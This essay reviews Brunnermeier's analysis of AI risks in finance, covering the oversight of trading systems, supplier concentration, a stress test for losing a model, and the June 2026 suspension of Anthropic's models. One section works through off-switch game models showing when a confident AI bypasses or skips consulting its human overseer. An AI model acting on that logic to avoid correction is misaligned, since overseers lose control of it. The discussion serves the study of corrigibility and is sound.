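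A supervisor can check such a model fairly easily. If it predicts that 1 percent of 1,000 loans will default in a year, she expects about ten defaults and can ask the bank to explain if there are thirty. She can also read the list of inputs and see how each affects the estimate. An AI trading system makes no single prediction that she can compare with the outcome, and it may change before she has enough data.

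The precedent is also less encouraging than Brunnermeier suggests. A bank that uses its own model can save money by making its loans look safer than they are. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules on bank capital, agreed to limit this benefit. A bank's capital requirement depends on its risk-weighted assets, and under the revised rules its own models can't reduce that figure below 72.5 percent of what the standard calculation gives. A supervisor of AI traders might well combine detailed models with a blunt limit in the same way.

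Vetting could also make trading systems more alike. If supervisors approve one design quickly because they know it well, firms will have a reason to copy it, which would increase the risk of herding.

### Systems that are unsure of their objective

Brunnermeier also suggests designing AI systems to treat their stated objectives as incomplete evidence of what people want. In finance, such a system would try to infer the preferences of the regulator and the central bank from their behaviour. He argues that this gives the system a reason to accept human oversight, unlike one that treats its objective as complete.

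His source is a simple model of a robot with an off switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give the robot three choices. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and let her decide. The robot wants whatever is best for her but isn't sure what that is. The incentive to ask her is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here U is the value of the action to her, π(U) is the probability that she allows it, and E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. The first term is the value of asking. The second is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is better.

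As an illustration, suppose a trading system is considering a large bond sale that has a 60 percent chance of being worth +10 to the people it serves and a 40 percent chance of being worth −20:

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Sell without asking | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask someone who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
| Ask someone who approves half of all requests at random | 0.5 × (−2) = −1 |

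Asking a perfect judge is best because she allows the good sales and stops the bad ones, but asking someone who decides at random is worse than doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a random decision can never be worth more than the better of acting and switching off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

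Asymmetric understanding could put a supervisor in a similar position, since she may not understand the sale well enough to judge it. If she judges correctly with probability q, whether the sale is good or bad, asking her is worth 14q − 8. This is still better than doing nothing if she is right more than about 57 percent of the time.

The more confident the system is, the more often the person must be right for asking her to be worthwhile. If the system thinks the sale has a 90 percent chance of being worth +10, selling without asking is worth 7, and asking is worth more only if she is right at least 82 percent of the time. If it is completely certain, it gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that when the person can make mistakes, the system will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain.

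Developers can't solve this by making the system as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A trading system has thousands, so a firm would lose a lot by using one that kept stopping to ask.

The original model also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files, and only she knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system. The assistant has code that works on just one of them, and only it knows which. These are the results of running the code:

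| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

All four cases are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to allow the code only on the new system, which is worth 1 on average. Both do better if the assistant runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which is worth 1.75. The assistant therefore bypasses the person half the time, although the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

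Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to ask if it observes everything the person observes. This condition resembles the strict, "nested" form of asymmetric understanding that Brunnermeier set aside because people keep some knowledge of their own. That knowledge gives the system a reason to consult them. If a central bank could tell the system everything it observed, that reason would disappear. Partial remedies can also backfire, because in some cases the assistant asks less often when the person knows more.

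Another possibility is to make accepting human control a separate goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that a small set of objectives is enough to guarantee this in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. The design includes a test of whether an instruction to switch off would work. Such a system would not depend on the supervisor having good judgment, but she would still have to decide when to switch it off.

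All these models leave out a conflict that is central in finance. Hadfield-Menell's robot and Garber's assistant share the person's objective, whereas a hedge fund buys a trading system to make money for its investors. The fund has no reason to install one that serves the central bank, so a regulator would have to require it. The system would also need to be very good at inferring what the central bank wants, including when the bank would prefer to rescue a failing market. If the fund could change the system's objective after the supervisor had approved it, the fund could use that ability to exploit the next rescue.

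## The pace of change, dependence on AI and concentrated supply

A human trading venue, a standby lending scheme and a trained staff of supervisors all take years to build. Brunnermeier therefore treats the transition to AI as a race between what AI systems understand and what society understands. He regards the gap between them as the main variable to watch, because people can vet a new system before its release only if someone they can justifiably trust understands it.

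### The J-curve

Brunnermeier graphs the race between AI's understanding and society's. AI's understanding rises during the transition and then levels off. Societal understanding first falls, as convincing fakes, new cyber weaknesses and decisions that nobody can reconstruct damage trust in experts and institutions. It recovers once people have learned more and built new institutions, which gives the curve its J shape. A faster transition makes the first fall deeper. If societal understanding falls to a tipping point, society loses the understanding it needs to regulate AI, weaker regulation allows more damage to trust, and societal understanding never recovers.

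A simple formula, which is an illustration and not in the paper, shows how a tipping point can arise:

yearly change in the gap = AI's progress − society's learning + 0.1 × the gap

The last term stands for the damage that a wide gap does to trust. If AI gains 2 points a year and society learns 4, a gap of 15 shrinks by half a point a year, but a gap of 25 grows by half a point in the first year and faster after that. The tipping point is a gap of 20. If AI gains 3 points a year, the tipping point drops to 10, and the gap of 15 starts to grow. Society can reverse this by learning 5 points a year, without slowing AI. Brunnermeier makes the same point in words. He wants to contain the gap, and accepts that faster learning and new institutions could do this as well as slower innovation could.

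AI companies have little reason to limit the damage to trust themselves. A company that releases a model early gains customers, while the damage falls on everybody, like smoke from a factory.

The graph contains no data, and its axes have no units. It also depends on AI's understanding levelling off, and Brunnermeier gives no reason why it would. If AI kept improving, society could recover from its setback and still fall further behind. He also draws the tipping point as a fixed level of societal understanding, although he explains the downward spiral by the size of the gap between AI's understanding and society's. If the tipping point is a fixed level, society is safe as long as its own understanding stays above that level, however far ahead AI gets.

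Brunnermeier goes well beyond his evidence when he suggests that, in the extreme, people might stop trusting science and return to mystical thinking. Doctors relied on aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and this didn't lead them to mystical thinking.

### Two loops that widen the gap

Brunnermeier describes two processes that could keep the gap growing. In the Learning Loop, customers hand more work to AI, AI companies learn from what customers type, the models improve, and customers hand over still more. A fund manager who asks a model to find the flaw in her plan to buy a shipping company's bonds reveals the plan before she gets an answer. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, calls this the "Reverse Information Paradox" because the older worry was that buyers of information had to pay before they knew what they were getting.

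Customers may also lose the advantage of knowing more about their own risks than companies do. A driver normally knows better than his insurer how carefully he drives, but a company with records of millions of drivers might predict his accidents better than he can. Brunnermeier and two co-authors call this inverse selection.

A bank can weaken the loop with a contract that forbids the AI company from learning from the bank's data, but it may not get every term it wants. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required 30-day retention of customer data for that model to study attempts to bypass its safeguards, and admitted that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. Keeping data for security is different from training on it, but customers who wanted the model had to accept the condition.

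In the Complexity Loop, AI agents make markets harder to follow, so people delegate to agents of their own, which makes markets even harder to follow. A company treasurer who no longer understands why the euro moves may let a program handle her currency trades. Other treasurers can't read her program, so the market becomes harder for them to understand too. Elsewhere in the paper, Brunnermeier expects such people to leave the market, which would also mean fewer people trade on their own judgement.

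### How one could measure the gap

Brunnermeier suggests that researchers measure asymmetric understanding, the gap between what AI systems and humans understand, separately for each domain. They could ask AI systems and panels of human experts the same questions, such as how bond yields will respond to each of 100 policy changes, and compare their answers with what happens. If the AI systems got 80 right and the experts 65, the gap would be 15 points. Repeating the exercise each year would show whether the gap was growing. But people would have to write the questions, so the measure would miss anything they hadn't thought of.

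Definition 2 also requires a score in each direction. Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulated Fed committee provides part of one, with an average error about a third smaller than that of a "no change" forecast. Nobody has produced the matching figure for a central bank's forecasts of AI traders.

A third possibility is to measure the gap as a length of time. Suppose supervisors need nine months to learn to predict how a new trading model behaves in tests, and developers release a new version every four months. By the time the supervisors understand one version, two newer ones are in use. This measure would be the most useful to supervisors, since it shows whether they can act before their knowledge goes out of date. It could also show progress, as it would have for the Go players who improved by studying AI.

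### Losing the alternative

Brunnermeier expects that once a society depends on AI, older methods will disappear, along with the knowledge of how to use them. Similarly, people who have used satellite navigation for years find it hard to buy a paper map and harder to read one.

Brunnermeier's financial example is cash. When most people pay by card, banks close cash machines, and the depots and vans that supply them disappear too. Nobody can rebuild this network in the week after a cyberattack. In April 2025 a blackout in Spain and Portugal stopped card payments, and people could pay only with cash. Several central banks keep an emergency supply of cash for this reason. Private firms have little incentive to pay for a fallback that the whole economy needs, so the state often has to provide it. The state may be unable to do so if the technology is foreign, which is one reason some central banks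 want their own digital currency.

Human skill is harder to keep in reserve than banknotes. Suppose a lender replaces 180 of its 200 credit officers with an AI model, and each officer can assess ten applications a day. If the model fails, the remaining 20 officers can assess only 200 applications a day, down from 2,000 with the full staff, and they may be out of practice. Keeping all 200 would defeat the purpose of buying the model. Keeping an older model ready would cost much less and would help if the new one became unavailable, but not if both had the same flaw.

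### When everyone has the same supplier

Dependence on AI becomes more dangerous when a few companies supply everyone. Suppose ten banks each use an AI model that has a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. If they use ten unrelated models, there is an 18 percent chance that at least one bank will have trouble, but almost no chance that all ten will. If they share one model, there is a 2 percent chance that all ten will have trouble at once. The average number of banks affected is the same, but when they share a model, no unaffected bank is left to take over the work if it fails.

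Brunnermeier adds that dominant suppliers could charge too much and lobby against regulation. A country that relied on foreign suppliers might be unable to enforce its own rules.

Banks seem to be spreading their business among more AI companies. Digital Journal reports that OpenAI supplied about half of the banking uses of AI with a disclosed supplier in 2024, but only a third by the end of 2025. The figures come from public announcements by 50 banks, so they leave out anything the banks didn't disclose. They also cover only the models, not the computers that run them. A workshop described in the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) found that the supply of both was concentrated, with limited alternatives, though its survey covered only the organisers' professional network. A bank that uses two models gains little protection against a data-centre failure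 if both run in the same data centre.

### Rajan's objection to interchangeable models

Brunnermeier wants regulators to act before a few companies dominate. He wants them to make it easy to switch between suppliers and versions, and to discourage AI companies from making their products too different from one another. Rajan agrees that concentration is a danger but objects that these measures would reduce "ownership concentration" but worsen "logical concentration". Even if ten companies owned the models, the models might all reason alike if they were close substitutes.

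This objection is strong because Brunnermeier relies on diversity elsewhere to prevent collusion among traders and shared mistakes among AI checkers. Kim and colleagues showed that models with different owners can still make the same errors.

One answer is for a regulator to require AI companies to accept instructions in a common format and let customers take their records with them. This would not make the models any more similar. But the banks want more than that, and Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2026), in *Banks to AI labs*, describe the aim as a system that delivers the same result whichever company's model it uses. That is harmless when the model summarises contracts, but if it decides whether to sell bonds, a bank that insists on the same result from every supplier is removing the differences between models' decisions that might stop a crash.

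### A stress test for losing a model

In an ordinary stress test, a central bank estimates whether banks would have enough capital left after a deep recession. Brunnermeier proposes a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or suddenly becomes unavailable. The test would check whether banks, exchanges and payment systems could switch to a rival or an older version and keep their critical functions running. He wants central banks to coordinate because banks in many countries use the same few models.

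If a model stopped working or its supplier withdrew it, the bank would notice at once, and the event would test how quickly it could switch to another. A compromised model would test whether the bank could detect the problem, because the model may go on giving plausible answers. The bank would then have to work out which past decisions to undo and whether older versions have the same fault.

Testing each bank separately would also miss the risk that they might all plan to switch to the same supplier at the same time. Each plan might be sound by itself, but if a supplier with half the market disappeared, its rivals would have to double their capacity to serve everyone who switched.

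### The withdrawal of June 2026

Brunnermeier's slides cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos in June 2026 as an example of dependence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

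The government was worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) writes that a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down the model, and cites reports that Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find too. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said the government and the partner who reported the problem considered it serious.

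Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos* that the government began to ease the controls on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the rest on 30 June, and access started to return the next day. Crosman (2026) reports in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that when a request triggers the restored model's security controls, the model passes it to an older one, Opus 4.8.

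Large banks cared about these models mainly because the models could find weaknesses in software. JPMorganChase had joined Anthropic's programme for testing Mythos (American Banker, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). Smaller banks lacked the money and computing power to use it, though the big banks shared data on their findings (The Star, *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, 2026). After the government order, the AI consultant Brian Rommele wrote that security teams using the models "suddenly had nothing". He was attacking Anthropic's leadership at the time and named no bank.

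The effects reached beyond the two models. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that JPMorganChase followed Goldman Sachs in cutting off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's models. JPMorganChase's chief data officer said the bank was too large and too embedded in the financial system to rely too much on one provider. But Morgan Stanley's head of technology pointed out that a bank that accepts some lock-in may get a product to market faster. Foreign banks began looking for more suppliers because they feared another sudden withdrawal, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, and some European regulators reportedly raised concentration risk in private.

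Neither American Banker nor Mousavizadeh and Ayles mention any interruption to payments or lending. But this was an easy test, because Gartner notes that Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few banks can have built anything important on it. Fortune (2026) also reports that Opus 4.8, the kind of previous-generation fallback that Brunnermeier recommends, stayed available throughout. A bank would have faced much more disruption if it had run its fraud checks on a model for two years and then lost every model from the same company.

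The case also shows a tension between Brunnermeier's proposals. He wants approval of AI products to be easy to revoke, but revoking approval of a widely used model is one of the shocks in his stress test. A regulator who hasn't checked that banks can manage without the model may not dare to revoke approval. He raises the same objection to kill switches.

### Sudden changes in value

Brunnermeier's second scenario is about who makes money from AI. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and in mid-2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. Both models performed nearly as well as the best Western ones at a fraction of the cost, and anyone could download them. Investors sharply marked down AI-related assets because they doubted that Western companies could keep charging high prices.

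In early 2026, the losers were companies that sell business software, many of which charge for each employee who uses it. In a hypothetical case, a customer pays $50 a month for each of 100 employees. If AI agents take over the work of 60 of them, the bill falls from $5,000 to $2,000. Fear of such losses wiped out roughly a fifth of the sector's market value within weeks. Traders called the sell-off the "SaaSpocalypse", after "software as a service". Investors can therefore lose money when AI gets more capable as well as when it gets cheaper.

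A fall of that size is much more dangerous when investors have bought the shares with borrowed money. In its July *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England found that hedge funds had borrowed significantly more to buy shares. It warned that these debts, together with heavy concentration in a few AI companies and similar bets by many traders, could amplify a fall. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank estimated in November that the largest technology companies would sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the previous year's total.

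Economists disagree about how far such losses would spread. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?*, Jonathan Parker of MIT argues that when chip makers lend to their customers, more of the risk stays inside the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks such lending makes the system more fragile.

This scenario doesn't require asymmetric understanding. Investors also misjudged railways and internet companies, and central banks already know how to test for a fall in share prices. But it complicates the remedy for concentration. If regulators made AI models cheap and interchangeable to prevent the first scenario, AI companies would lose pricing power, and their shares and bonds would probably fall. This would help to cause the second scenario.

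### What authorities had done by late 2026

The Bank of England has gone further than most towards the tests Brunnermeier wants. In April it said it was testing whether AI could cause herding during market stress (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In November its financial stability committee examined what might happen when many AI agents react to similar information (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

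Britain has a regime that lets regulators directly oversee outside suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms. In April, Members of Parliament criticised the Treasury for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime before the end of 2026. In July, the Bank of England was still stressing that the regime had to be put into operation. UK Finance, the banks' trade group, notes that the Bank's July analysis covered AI companies as common points of failure, including the possibility that a shared service is shut down as a precaution. The Bank was considering AI scenarios for its cyber and operational tests.

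The European Central Bank, whose board Brunnermeier may soon join, had concentrated on cyberattacks. It told the largest euro-area banks to submit plans by 31 October for dealing with AI-enabled attacks, Ara reports. It also made banks' use of AI a supervisory priority for 2026 to 2028 and collected information on their AI strategies, according to a letter from the ECB (2026) to a member of the European Parliament. An EU law on digital resilience partly covers supplier risk by setting requirements for banks' outside technology providers, according to Raconteur. ECB researchers had already warned that relying on a few AI suppliers could make the financial system more fragile, according to Central Banking's *ECB warns against AI market concentration in financial services*.

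International bodies also put cyberattacks first. In June, the International Monetary Fund published *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026). Andrew Bailey heads the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, a global body of financial authorities. In August, he wrote to G20 finance officials that advanced AI could make attacks faster and cheaper, according to Slashdot's *Bank of England Chief Warns New AI Models Threaten Global Financial Stability* (2026).

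India's central bank proposed a rule that is more directly relevant to dependence. It would require banks to have a kill switch for their AI models, Mousavizadeh and Ayles report. A bank can't safely switch off a model without a replacement, so the rule could push banks to keep a fallback.

Preparing for a cyberattack covers part of what Brunnermeier has in mind, since a bank whose AI supplier has been hacked also has to switch suppliers. But the length of the exercise matters. Anthropic's models were unavailable for nearly three weeks, and a bank can't postpone its fraud checks that long, even if it can manage an afternoon without them.
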